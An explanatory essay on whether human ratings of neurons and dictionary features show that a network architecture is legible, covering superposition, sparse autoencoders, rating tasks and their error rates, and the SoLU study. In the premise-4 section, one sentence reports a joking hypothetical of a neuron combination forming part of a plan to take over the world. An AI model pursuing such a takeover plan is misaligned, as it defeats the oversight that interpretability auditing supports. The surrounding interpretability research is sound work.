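# Human ratings of neurons and features as evidence that a network architecture is legible

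## Units, legibility and the argument that links them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computation inside it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a practical test of success. A person understands how a network reaches its decisions when knowing the mechanism lets them predict what the network will do or achieve another practical end, such as controlling it more precisely.

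Most of this work starts from a finished network. Some researchers start instead with the architecture, which is the network's design, such as its activation function or pattern of connections, rather than the weights it learns in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Softmax Linear Units* that many architectures may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easily people can reverse engineer them. They proposed a changed activation function to make networks easier to reverse engineer. Another approach is the weight-sparse transformer, in which training holds most of the connection weights at zero. Both aim for legibility, meaning how readily a person can get from a network's internals to a correct account of what it does.

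Much of the evidence for legibility comes from human ratings. Researchers pick one small part of a network, called a unit, and show a person evidence about it, usually the inputs that activate it most strongly (its top activating examples). The person's verdict, or score on a test, is an interpretability rating. Depending on the design, the unit may be a neuron, a feature from a learned dictionary, a single weight or a learned curve. A verdict on one unit doesn't explain a whole behaviour, so researchers need an argument that connects the two.

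### Layers, activations and neurons

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Its outputs are called activations, and they change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Elhage and colleagues liken the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables hold.

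The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps one list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each of its blocks has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Inside the MLP, one matrix turns the token's list into a longer one, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix shortens the list. The nonlinear function's results are the MLP activations, and the second matrix's result is the MLP output.

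It makes sense to speak of neurons in the first of those places and not in the second. Take a list of activations *h* that feeds straight into a matrix *V*. One could scramble the entries of *h* with any invertible matrix *M* and build the correction into the next step:

(*VM*⁻¹)(*Mh*) = *Vh*

The network behaves exactly as before, yet every entry now means something else, so the original coordinates were not special. This changes when a nonlinear function is placed in between, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, (*VM*⁻¹)ReLU(*Mh*) in general differs from *V*ReLU(*h*), so changing the coordinates this way usually changes the output. The nonlinearity has singled out one set of coordinates, which researchers call a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron"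 for a coordinate in a privileged basis, because it only makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable in such a basis. By that rule, the MLP activations are neurons, but the entries of the residual stream, the attention vectors and the MLP output are not.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". The common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A privileged basis makes that direction more likely to line up with a single neuron, but does not guarantee it.

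### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, *n*₁ and *n*₂, and three features of a page would help the network: chess notation, a recipe, Korean text. Chess switches on *n*₁, a recipe switches on *n*₂, and Korean switches on both. The next layer can recover all three with

chess = ReLU(*n*₁ − *n*₂), recipe = ReLU(*n*₂ − *n*₁), Korean = ReLU(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1)

| Page contains | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | chess | recipe | Korean |
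|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| chess and a recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network gets the last row wrong, treating an English page that contains both a chess game and a recipe as Korean. Such pages are rare, so the error does little harm, and this scheme lets two neurons represent three features. The superposition hypothesis holds that real networks do this on a large scale, storing more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting errors interference. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom appear together.

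Both neurons in the table are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Someone who looked at the top activating examples of *n*₁ would find a mix of chess games and Korean pages. Korean has a clean direction of its own, the diagonal between the two neurons, but nobody will find it by looking at one neuron at a time.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each of which calls for a different next token. Error is measured by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with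 certainty and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though no features overlap. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, because language models train on cross-entropy. Under other measures of error, the polysemantic neuron may not have the lower loss.

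Researchers also disagree about what counts as unrelated. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, from the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejected both the example and superposition as its cause. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he argues that the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The V-shape reading is more than a relabelling, because people can test it against the neuron's responses to new images. But Nanda's objection still matters for counting polysemantic neurons, because a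 strict rater and a generous one can classify the same neuron differently. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, concede that the label can depend on what one chooses to treat as a single concept.

### Dictionaries, circuits and ablations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

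*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant offset, each *d*ᵢ is a direction of length one, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of feature *i* on this input, which the SAE computes with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. In the chess example, the activations (1, 1) could be represented as "chess plus recipe", at a total strength of 2, or as one step along the diagonal, at a strength of √2, about 1.41. The penalty is smaller for the diagonal, so Korean gets its own unit. The original network has not changed. The reconstruction is only approximate, so the dictionary misses part of what the network computes.

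A circuit is a set of units and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The way to test such a claim is ablation: fix some units at zero, or at their average value over many inputs, and see what changes. Averages are often the safer choice, because a zero may be a value that the unit never takes in normal use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score a circuit by ablating everything outside it:

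faithfulness = (score with only the circuit left − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole network − score with everything ablated)

If the whole network scores "are" 4 points above the alternative, the circuit alone 3 points above, and the fully ablated network 0 points above, faithfulness is 0.75. The reverse test is to ablate the circuit itself, which should destroy the behaviour. A circuit can do well on the first test and badly on the second when the network has another way to compute the same answer. More broadly, faithfulness is how closely an explanation of a unit or circuit matches what the network computes.

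### Looking clear, being right, and checking a behaviour

People use "interpretable" to mean quite different things. In the least demanding sense, a unit looks understandable if a person who sees the evidence quickly comes up with a plausible description. Suppose the evidence for neuron *n*₁ comes from a collection of English pages, and every example is about chess. The rater writes "chess" with full confidence but is wrong, because the neuron also fires on Korean.

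A good description of what activates a unit is not enough to understand it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, separate the inputs that make a neuron fire from what it contributes to the output. One neuron in their study pushes a language model towards the word "John", whether the name refers to a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its contribution is the same each time. The automatic description of when it fires does not mention "John".

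Explaining a whole behaviour takes more than labelling a unit correctly. Someone might want to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in Korean, and why. A correct label on a Korean-text unit would give them somewhere to start, but they would still have to trace what the network does with that unit and test their explanation on cases that could refute it. Sharkey and colleagues similarly divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. They complain that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

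### The argument in five premises

An audit is an attempt to find out what a model does, or why, and to say so correctly within limited time. The case for choosing an architecture because its units get good ratings needs all of the following:

1. Ratings track what units really do.
2. Differences in ratings come from the architecture, and not from the test or the choice of unit.
3. The rated units carry the behaviour that matters.
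4. Understanding of units adds up to understanding of a behaviour.
5. Auditors who receive such a network therefore work faster and are right more often.

The English-only chess neuron shows how premise 1 can fail. Bricken and colleagues ask for much more than a plausible label. They want a description of when the unit is active that stays accurate on varied data, including examples built to test it, and a matching account of how the unit affects later layers.

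Premise 2 is easy to violate without noticing. If one group of raters judges neurons and another judges dictionary features, the gap between their scores may reflect only the choice of unit, not the network's design. Even the word "neuron" can refer to different units. Arora and colleagues object that earlier circuit studies compared learned features with MLP outputs, which have no privileged basis, when the fair comparison was with MLP activations.

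Premise 3 concerns coverage, the share of a network's behaviour that passes through the units people rated. An architecture could have very clear neurons while much of its computation happens in attention or in the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. An auditor may also care about something the model does once in a million inputs, and high coverage on ordinary text is weak evidence that the rated units account for it.

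The best argument for premise 4 is that the number of possible states of a layer grows exponentially with its number of features, *N*. If the features can be understood independently, a person has *N* things to learn instead of something on the order of exp(*N*). The worry is that they may not be independently understandable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Nanda's deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. But a thousand units make 499,500 pairs, plus larger groups, and even a perfect label on each unit would not establish what the combinations do.

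Auditors can already question the model, read its outputs and try unusual inputs, so premise 5 holds only if readable units improve on what auditors can do with those methods alone. Researchers can test this directly by giving people networks to audit and recording their speed and mistakes. A good result would count in an architecture's favour even if some of the earlier premises were false, although the ratings would not then explain it. Without such a test, the case for the architecture rests entirely on premises 1 to 4.

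A team that dislikes its sparse autoencoder can train another on the same model, at some expense. But developers choose the architecture before training, and changing it later usually means training the model again from the start, a cost that Sharkey and colleagues call potentially excessive. They mention fine-tuning a finished model for interpretability as a cheaper route. They also note that many attempts to build readable activations into a network have performed worse than ordinary designs. A developer who picks an architecture for its unit ratings may therefore lose capability at the outset, and may learn only after training whether auditors benefit.

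## What a human rating of a unit measures

Premise 1 is that ratings track what units really do. Whether this is true depends on the rating task. Researchers have used several tasks, which differ in what the rater sees and how easy it is to score well by chance.

### Six rating tasks

| Task | What the rater sees | What researchers score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Top activating examples | Share of units the rater calls interpretable | None built in |
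| Graded scale | Top activating examples and a description | How well the description fits them | None built in |
| Forced choice | Examples with strong and weak responses, then two new inputs | How often the rater picks the input that activates the unit | 50% |
| Pointing | Examples of the unit firing, then a new input | Whether the rater marks the place where it fires | The share of the input where it fires |
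| Free-text naming | Top activating examples | How well the rater's description predicts the unit on other inputs | Depends on the prediction test; 0 for a correlation |
| Finding the intruder | Four inputs that activate the unit and one that does not | How often the rater finds the odd one out | 20% |

Elhage and colleagues used the yes/no verdict to compare architectures. Some of the authors rated the neurons without knowing which network each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 text snippets, shaded to show how strongly the neuron fired on each token. They passed the neuron if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. A pass means someone quickly found a rule to fit the strongest activations. The task has no chance level, so a pass rate is hard to interpret until raters have done the same task on material with no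 pattern in it.

When the scale is graded instead of pass or fail, the rater usually judges a description written by another person or a program. A high grade means that the description fits the examples on the screen.

A forced choice is a harder test because the rater has to predict the unit's response to something new, but a rater can still choose correctly without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which includes a control experiment on this problem, gives an example from an image model. The weakly activating images clearly show that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough for a rater to pick the right image, although it is hard to say what the unit does detect.

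Pointing requires the rater to know where in an input the unit responds, not only which topics go with it. If a unit responds to 5% of an image, a random click lands in the right place 5% of the time. Researchers who study language models use a simpler version called fuzzing, in which the judge sees a highlighted token and decides whether the unit responds there. In a looser version, called detection, the judge decides only whether the unit responds anywhere in the passage. In both, the judge is usually another language model.

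Free-text naming is the hardest task for raters, because they have to come up with the hypothesis. A fluent name is weak evidence until someone tests it by predicting the unit's activations on other inputs. Poor predictions may mean that the unit is incoherent, that the rater chose the wrong words, or that no short phrase fits.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid that ambiguity by not using names. They call a unit interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words. They adapted the intruder task from earlier work on lists of words and tried it on 105 features from sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They did the human rating themselves.

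Each trial had five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature at a similar strength, because all four came from the same decile of the feature's activations. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Highlighting marked the active tokens in the four real examples and random tokens in the intruder, so that its presence would not reveal which passage was the intruder.

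The raters found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest decile. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Scores for single features are rough, because each got only 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials, the score for a feature whose true accuracy is 64% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

A neuron can score high on this task even if it has more than one meaning. Suppose that the neuron *n*₁ from the earlier example fires equally often on chess and on Korean pages, and that the intruder is a recipe. A rater who doesn't know what the neuron does can still look for a page that matches no other. Half of the time, the four activating pages split 4–0 or 2–2 between chess and Korean, and only the recipe is unmatched. The other half of the time they split 3–1, so two pages are unmatched and the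 rater has to guess between them. The rater's expected accuracy is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%, well above the average that Paulo and Belrose found for real features. A neuron with many unrelated meanings would score much lower, so the task does penalise polysemanticity, but it is poor at detecting neurons with only two meanings.

All six tasks concern the inputs that activate a unit. None tests what the unit contributes to the output, which is what made Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron understandable.

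### What top examples leave out

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that top activating examples can mislead. BERT is an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers ran sentences from several collections through it and looked at those that gave the highest value for entry 221 in the list. From the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. From Wikipedia, they were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. From a collection of novels, they were sentences in which a character takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one collection would have formed a clear and confident interpretation of the entry, but that interpretation would have depended on the collection.

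To find out how common this was, they had annotators look for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top examples for one of BERT's entries, the top examples for a random direction in activation space, or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was random or top-activating.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
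|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as single entries. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest along almost any direction have something in common. Each collection fills a different region of the space, so what those sentences have in common differs between collections. On average, an entry had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

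This result may not extend to MLP neurons, which might beat random directions. The entries tested here, which the paper calls neurons, come from the model's final hidden state. That state has no privileged basis in the sense used above, so there was little reason to expect its entries to beat random directions. The standard for a pattern was also lenient. The patterns in single entries covered 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, which would often fail an 80% rule. Some directions did carry a stable meaning. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily along an entry for 23% to 30% of word-entry pairs within one collection, and for 1.9% across all four. The 1.9% is small but far more than chance would produce.

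Two people can agree on a clear pattern in a direction that the network had no particular reason to use, and that finding does carry over to other units. The last row of the table also gives a rough idea of how often raters see patterns that aren't there. If only one of the two annotators had judged each random set, about a third would have passed.

Top examples are also a tiny sample. Ten sentences from a collection of 200,000 are 0.005% of it, and they don't show what the unit does when it is only moderately active. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that this makes units look more interpretable than they are, since accuracy fell as activations got weaker, although it stayed above chance even in the lowest decile. They also asked a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to find the one passage of five that activated the same feature at a different strength. If features were on-off detectors with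 one meaning, strong and weak examples would look alike and the model would do no better than chance, which is 20%. It reached 51% when four passages came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their own yes/no metric because of the same problem, particularly where researchers optimise a network for clean top activations.

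A rater who sees only activating inputs also never sees the inputs that should have activated the unit but didn't. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in terms of recall and precision in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Grading a description against top examples measures only recall, the share of the unit's activating inputs that fit the description. It doesn't measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit.

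Suppose 1,000 of a million pages are about chess, and a unit fires on only 50 of them, all about endgames. Every top example is about chess, so raters give the label "chess" the highest score. As a predictor of when the unit fires, the label has 100% recall but only 5% precision, and an auditor who relied on it would expect the unit to fire on 950 pages where it doesn't. The intruder task would not reveal the mistake either, because the intruder is usually about an unrelated topic. To notice it, raters would need to see near misses, such as pages about chess openings.

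A correlation between the label and the unit's activation takes both kinds of error into account. When the label and the activation are both yes-or-no and both rare, the correlation is approximately

ρ ≈ √(precision × recall)

which here comes to √0.05, or about 0.22.

### Experts, crowdworkers and the bar for a pass

Raters who see the same evidence also apply different standards. The six annotators in the BERT study each reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction on average. One of the three raters in Elhage and colleagues' study was less willing to ignore small activations and passed about 20% of the neurons in ordinary transformers, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% in the modified networks, so the difference between the architectures was about twice as large for the stricter rater.

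Ratings also depend on the raters' expertise. Oikarinen and colleagues compared crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with three of the paper's authors. Both groups marked which images contained a named concept. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In a trial run on ten neurons, kappa was 0.774 for the authors and 0.395 for the crowdworkers. In the main study, the crowdworkers' agreement fell to between 0.19 and 0.27, partly because some of the descriptions were poor or ambiguous. The researchers warn that crowdworkers may also favour simple descriptions over correct ones that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

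Expert raters are more consistent. On 40 features that two people rated in the intruder task, the two scores had a correlation of 0.87. But experts who rate units for their own study know what they are looking for, and there are too few of them to rate thousands of units.

### Rating the whole range of activations

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the crowdsourcing study, is an attempt to get reliable ratings from unreliable raters without showing them only top examples. The ratings are used to estimate the correlation, over 50,000 images, between how strongly a neuron responds to an image and whether the image contains the described concept. Labelling every image three times costs about $600 for one neuron and one description.

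The labels are also noisy. Crowdworkers in the trial run were wrong about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images and one person labels each image, the crowdworkers will correctly identify about 38 images that contain the concept and mistakenly flag roughly 11,500 that don't.

The researchers cut the cost first by choosing images more carefully. Write *a*(*x*) for the neuron's activation on image *x* and *c*(*x*) for the concept label, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation is then the average of *a*(*x*)*c*(*x*) over all images. Most images contribute very little to it, and a small random sample may contain no image with the concept at all. The estimate varies least if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its contribution:

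*q*(*x*) ∝ |*a*(*x*)*c*(*x*)|

*c*(*x*) is unknown until the raters answer, so the researchers approximated it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They gave this approximation 80% of the weight in selecting images and uniform sampling the other 20%. To undo the bias towards informative images, they multiplied each image's contribution to the estimate by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. This importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. It helped most with concepts that SigLIP recognised well, and hardly at all where SigLIP was close to guessing.

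The second saving comes from combining ratings with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose that a concept is present in 5% of images and that each rater is wrong 23% of the time. If two of three raters answer yes, one yes cancels the no, and the other multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. The odds go from 5:95 to roughly 17:95, so the probability that the concept is present is only 15%, although a majority vote would have recorded it as present. If all three raters answer yes, the probability is 66%. Using Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3.

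Together, the two techniques made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. A study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. At this budget, the researchers expected the correlations to be off by 20% to 25% of their value.

They used the method to compare five programs that write descriptions of neurons. They tested the programs on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16. The table gives the average correlation over the two networks. One column uses the same prior probability for every image, so the labels come from people alone, and the other uses a prior from SigLIP.

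| Program | Human labels only | With SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| DnD | 0.085 | 0.104 |

Linear Explanations came first, probably because it is the only one of the five that fits a neuron's whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use large language models, tended to write overly specific descriptions of the top examples. But Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant only with the SigLIP prior. The tested version also uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so part of its advantage in the second column may come from using the same model for both the prior and the descriptions.

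The best average is only about 0.2, roughly what "chess" scored for the endgame unit. It is low partly because the descriptions were limited to one concept per neuron, and partly because some neurons respond to unrelated concepts. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates, while a ViT-B-16 neuron that seemed to respond only to mountain goats scored above 0.5.

The study's results show that the ranking of two architectures can depend on how the scores are computed, though the study was not a comparison of architectures. With Linear Explanations and human labels only, ResNet-50's neurons scored slightly higher than ViT-B-16's, at 0.126 against 0.102. When the SigLIP prior was added, with the same neurons, descriptions and human answers, ResNet-50's neurons scored lower, at 0.180 against 0.245.

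### Units from untrained networks

A rating can be accurate without measuring anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. These copies can't do anything useful, so their units contain no learned computation.

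The scores were automated. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on text that activated them, and then used the descriptions to do the fuzzing task. Each score was an AUROC, the probability that Llama ranks a correct example above an incorrect one (chance is 0.5). In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. In the smallest models, features from random networks scored worse, which agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

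Features in random networks seem to score well because a random network still preserves a lot of information about its input. If the word "apple" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for "apple" after several layers of random weights, and "fires on the word apple" is an easy description to write and verify. Heap and colleagues ran a control that replaced each token with new random noise every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

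It is less certain that human raters would be equally generous to random networks. The human annotators in the BERT study looked at random directions in a trained model, which is a different control. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.77 between automated fuzzing scores and human accuracy in the intruder task, but all of their features came from a trained model. Still, a feature that fires on a single highlighted word should be very easy for a person in the intruder task, which is a good reason to expect high human scores for random networks too.

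When architectures are compared, one could score higher because of how it passes its input along before any training. Researchers can check this by having people rate units from an untrained copy of each architecture. A difference already present in the untrained copies is not evidence that one architecture learns more understandable computations than the other.

### How rating errors distort a comparison

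Suppose that a share *t* of a network's units is truly understandable, that raters pass a share *s* of those, and that they wrongly pass a share *f* of the rest. The observed pass rate is

observed = *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*

In each of two hypothetical designs, A and B, 30% of the units are truly understandable, and raters pass 80% of those. Raters wrongly pass 15% of the remaining units in design A and 50% in design B.

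- Design A: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 34.5%
- Design B: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 59%

The designs' ratings differ by 24.5 points, even though their units are equally legible. Honest raters who don't know which design a unit comes from can still produce this gap. Design B only has to make a unit's strongest activations look tidier without changing what the unit does the rest of the time.

Errors can also make a real difference look smaller. If raters pass 80% of understandable units and wrongly pass 20% of the others in both designs, the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.6*t*, where *t* is the true share of understandable units. The observed gap between the designs is then 60% of the true gap, so an observed gap of 25 points implies a true gap of about 42. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether an observed gap of about 25 points reflects a true gap of zero, as in the first case, or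 one of about 42.

To tell them apart, someone has to measure the error rates separately for each design, by taking a random sample of the rated units, both passes and failures, and studying them far more thoroughly. This is slow work. Elhage and colleagues mention that verifying a handful of curve-detecting neurons in an image model took two papers and seven lines of evidence. But the sample need not be very large. If the thorough study found 50 units in each design that are truly not understandable, the standard errors would be about 5 percentage points for a false-pass rate of 15% and 7 for a rate of 50%, easily small enough to tell the two rates apart.

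## Softmax linear units: a changed activation function

The study of softmax linear units (SoLU) is the clearest test by human raters of whether an architectural change makes neurons easier to read. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic changed one function inside the MLP, trained language models with and without the change, and rated neurons from both. Because they rated top activating examples, the study is open to the error just described: a design could score higher only because its strongest activations look tidier. The risk is greater than usual here because SoLU directly changes how strong activations compare with weak ones.

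### How SoLU suppresses weak activations

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU:

GeLU(*x*) ≈ *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*)

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. GeLU therefore passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero. It treats each neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which compares all the neurons in the layer:

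SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*), where softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The softmax values add up to 1, so one neuron's share can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with three layers of four neurons each. The table also includes GeLU for comparison.

| Input | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.0, 0.85, 4.0, 0.85) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
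| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.0, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7, and the four exponentials add up to 114.6. Each 4 gets a share of 54.6/114.6, or 0.476, and each 1 gets 0.024. Multiplying the shares by the inputs gives 1.9 and 0.02, so the strong neurons are 80 times as active as the weak ones, compared with about 5 times under GeLU. The other two rows show that SoLU preserves a signal concentrated in one neuron but cuts a signal spread evenly over four neurons to a quarter. It would cut a signal spread evenly over a thousand neurons to a thousandth.

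This makes superposition difficult. In the earlier example, two neurons carried three features: chess, recipes and Korean text. Suppose the inputs to SoLU are now (4, 0) for chess, (0, 4) for a recipe and (4, 4) for Korean. The outputs are about (3.9, 0), (0, 3.9) and (2, 2). Korean lies almost exactly halfway between the other two, so a weighted sum in the next layer can hardly be high for Korean and low for both chess and recipes. The network has to give Korean its own neuron or not represent it at all.

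### The performance cost and the added LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as standard models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a network that can't overlap its features can represent fewer of them.

Elhage and colleagues removed the penalty by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, then usually applies a learned rescaling. With it, SoLU models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like standard models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. The two designs were also about equal across seven benchmarks, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Training slowed by less than 1%.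 They reused the standard models' settings, so tuning might have improved SoLU further.

The original reason for adding LayerNorm was to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. Elhage and colleagues later came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from superposition getting through after all. Because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, multiplying the whole list by a constant makes no difference to its output. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

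LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* · exp(*x*))

The exponential still exaggerates the differences between neurons on any one token. But the shrinking of spread-out signals, which was half of the original idea, has no effect on anything the network does later. Two tokens in a layer of four neurons show the difference, leaving out the learned rescaling:

| | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
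| Token A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Token B | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.16, 0.16, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first neuron is 24 times as active on token A as on token B. After LayerNorm, it is 1.7 times as active, and the two tokens' activation vectors have the same length. The raters saw activations from before LayerNorm, but the next matrix receives the activations from after it. A rater who looked at the first neuron's top examples would see tokens like A but not B.

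Because of this cancellation, replacing SoLU(*x*) with *x* · exp(*x*) in a trained network, with LayerNorm left in place, would not change the network's behavior apart from rounding. Elhage and colleagues mention this equivalence as a way to save a little computation during training. But the top activating examples could change. On a third token with the input (5, 5, 0, 0), the first neuron's activation is 2.5 under SoLU, below the 3.8 for token A. Under the exponential version it is 742, well above the 218 for token A. Raters could therefore give different verdicts on the same neuron in two networks that behave identically. Nobody seems to have rated the exponential version, so it is unknown how much of SoLU's advantage depends on this choice.

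### The rating study

Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. They used the yes/no verdict and 80% rule described earlier, spending one or two minutes on each neuron. The models came in five sizes, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, the raters judged 60 random neurons from the standard model and 60 from the SoLU model, blind and in random order, for a total of 600. They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

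Elhage and colleagues expected mistakes in both directions from such quick judgments, but argued that the measure was still useful, partly because being easy to interpret is valuable in itself. A large model has too many neurons for anyone to spend weeks on each, so people are more likely to reverse engineer big groups of neurons if most take only a minute or two.

| Models | Standard | SoLU | Gain in points | 95% interval for the gain |
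|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers, pooled | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% | 9 | −8 to 26 |

The intervals come from a simple binomial calculation that treats every neuron as an independent yes-or-no trial. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates and *n* is the number of neurons from each design, the standard error of the gain is

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

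The standard error is 4.4 points for the four smaller sizes together (*n* = 240) and 8.8 points for the 64-layer models (*n* = 60). The interval extends about two standard errors each way.

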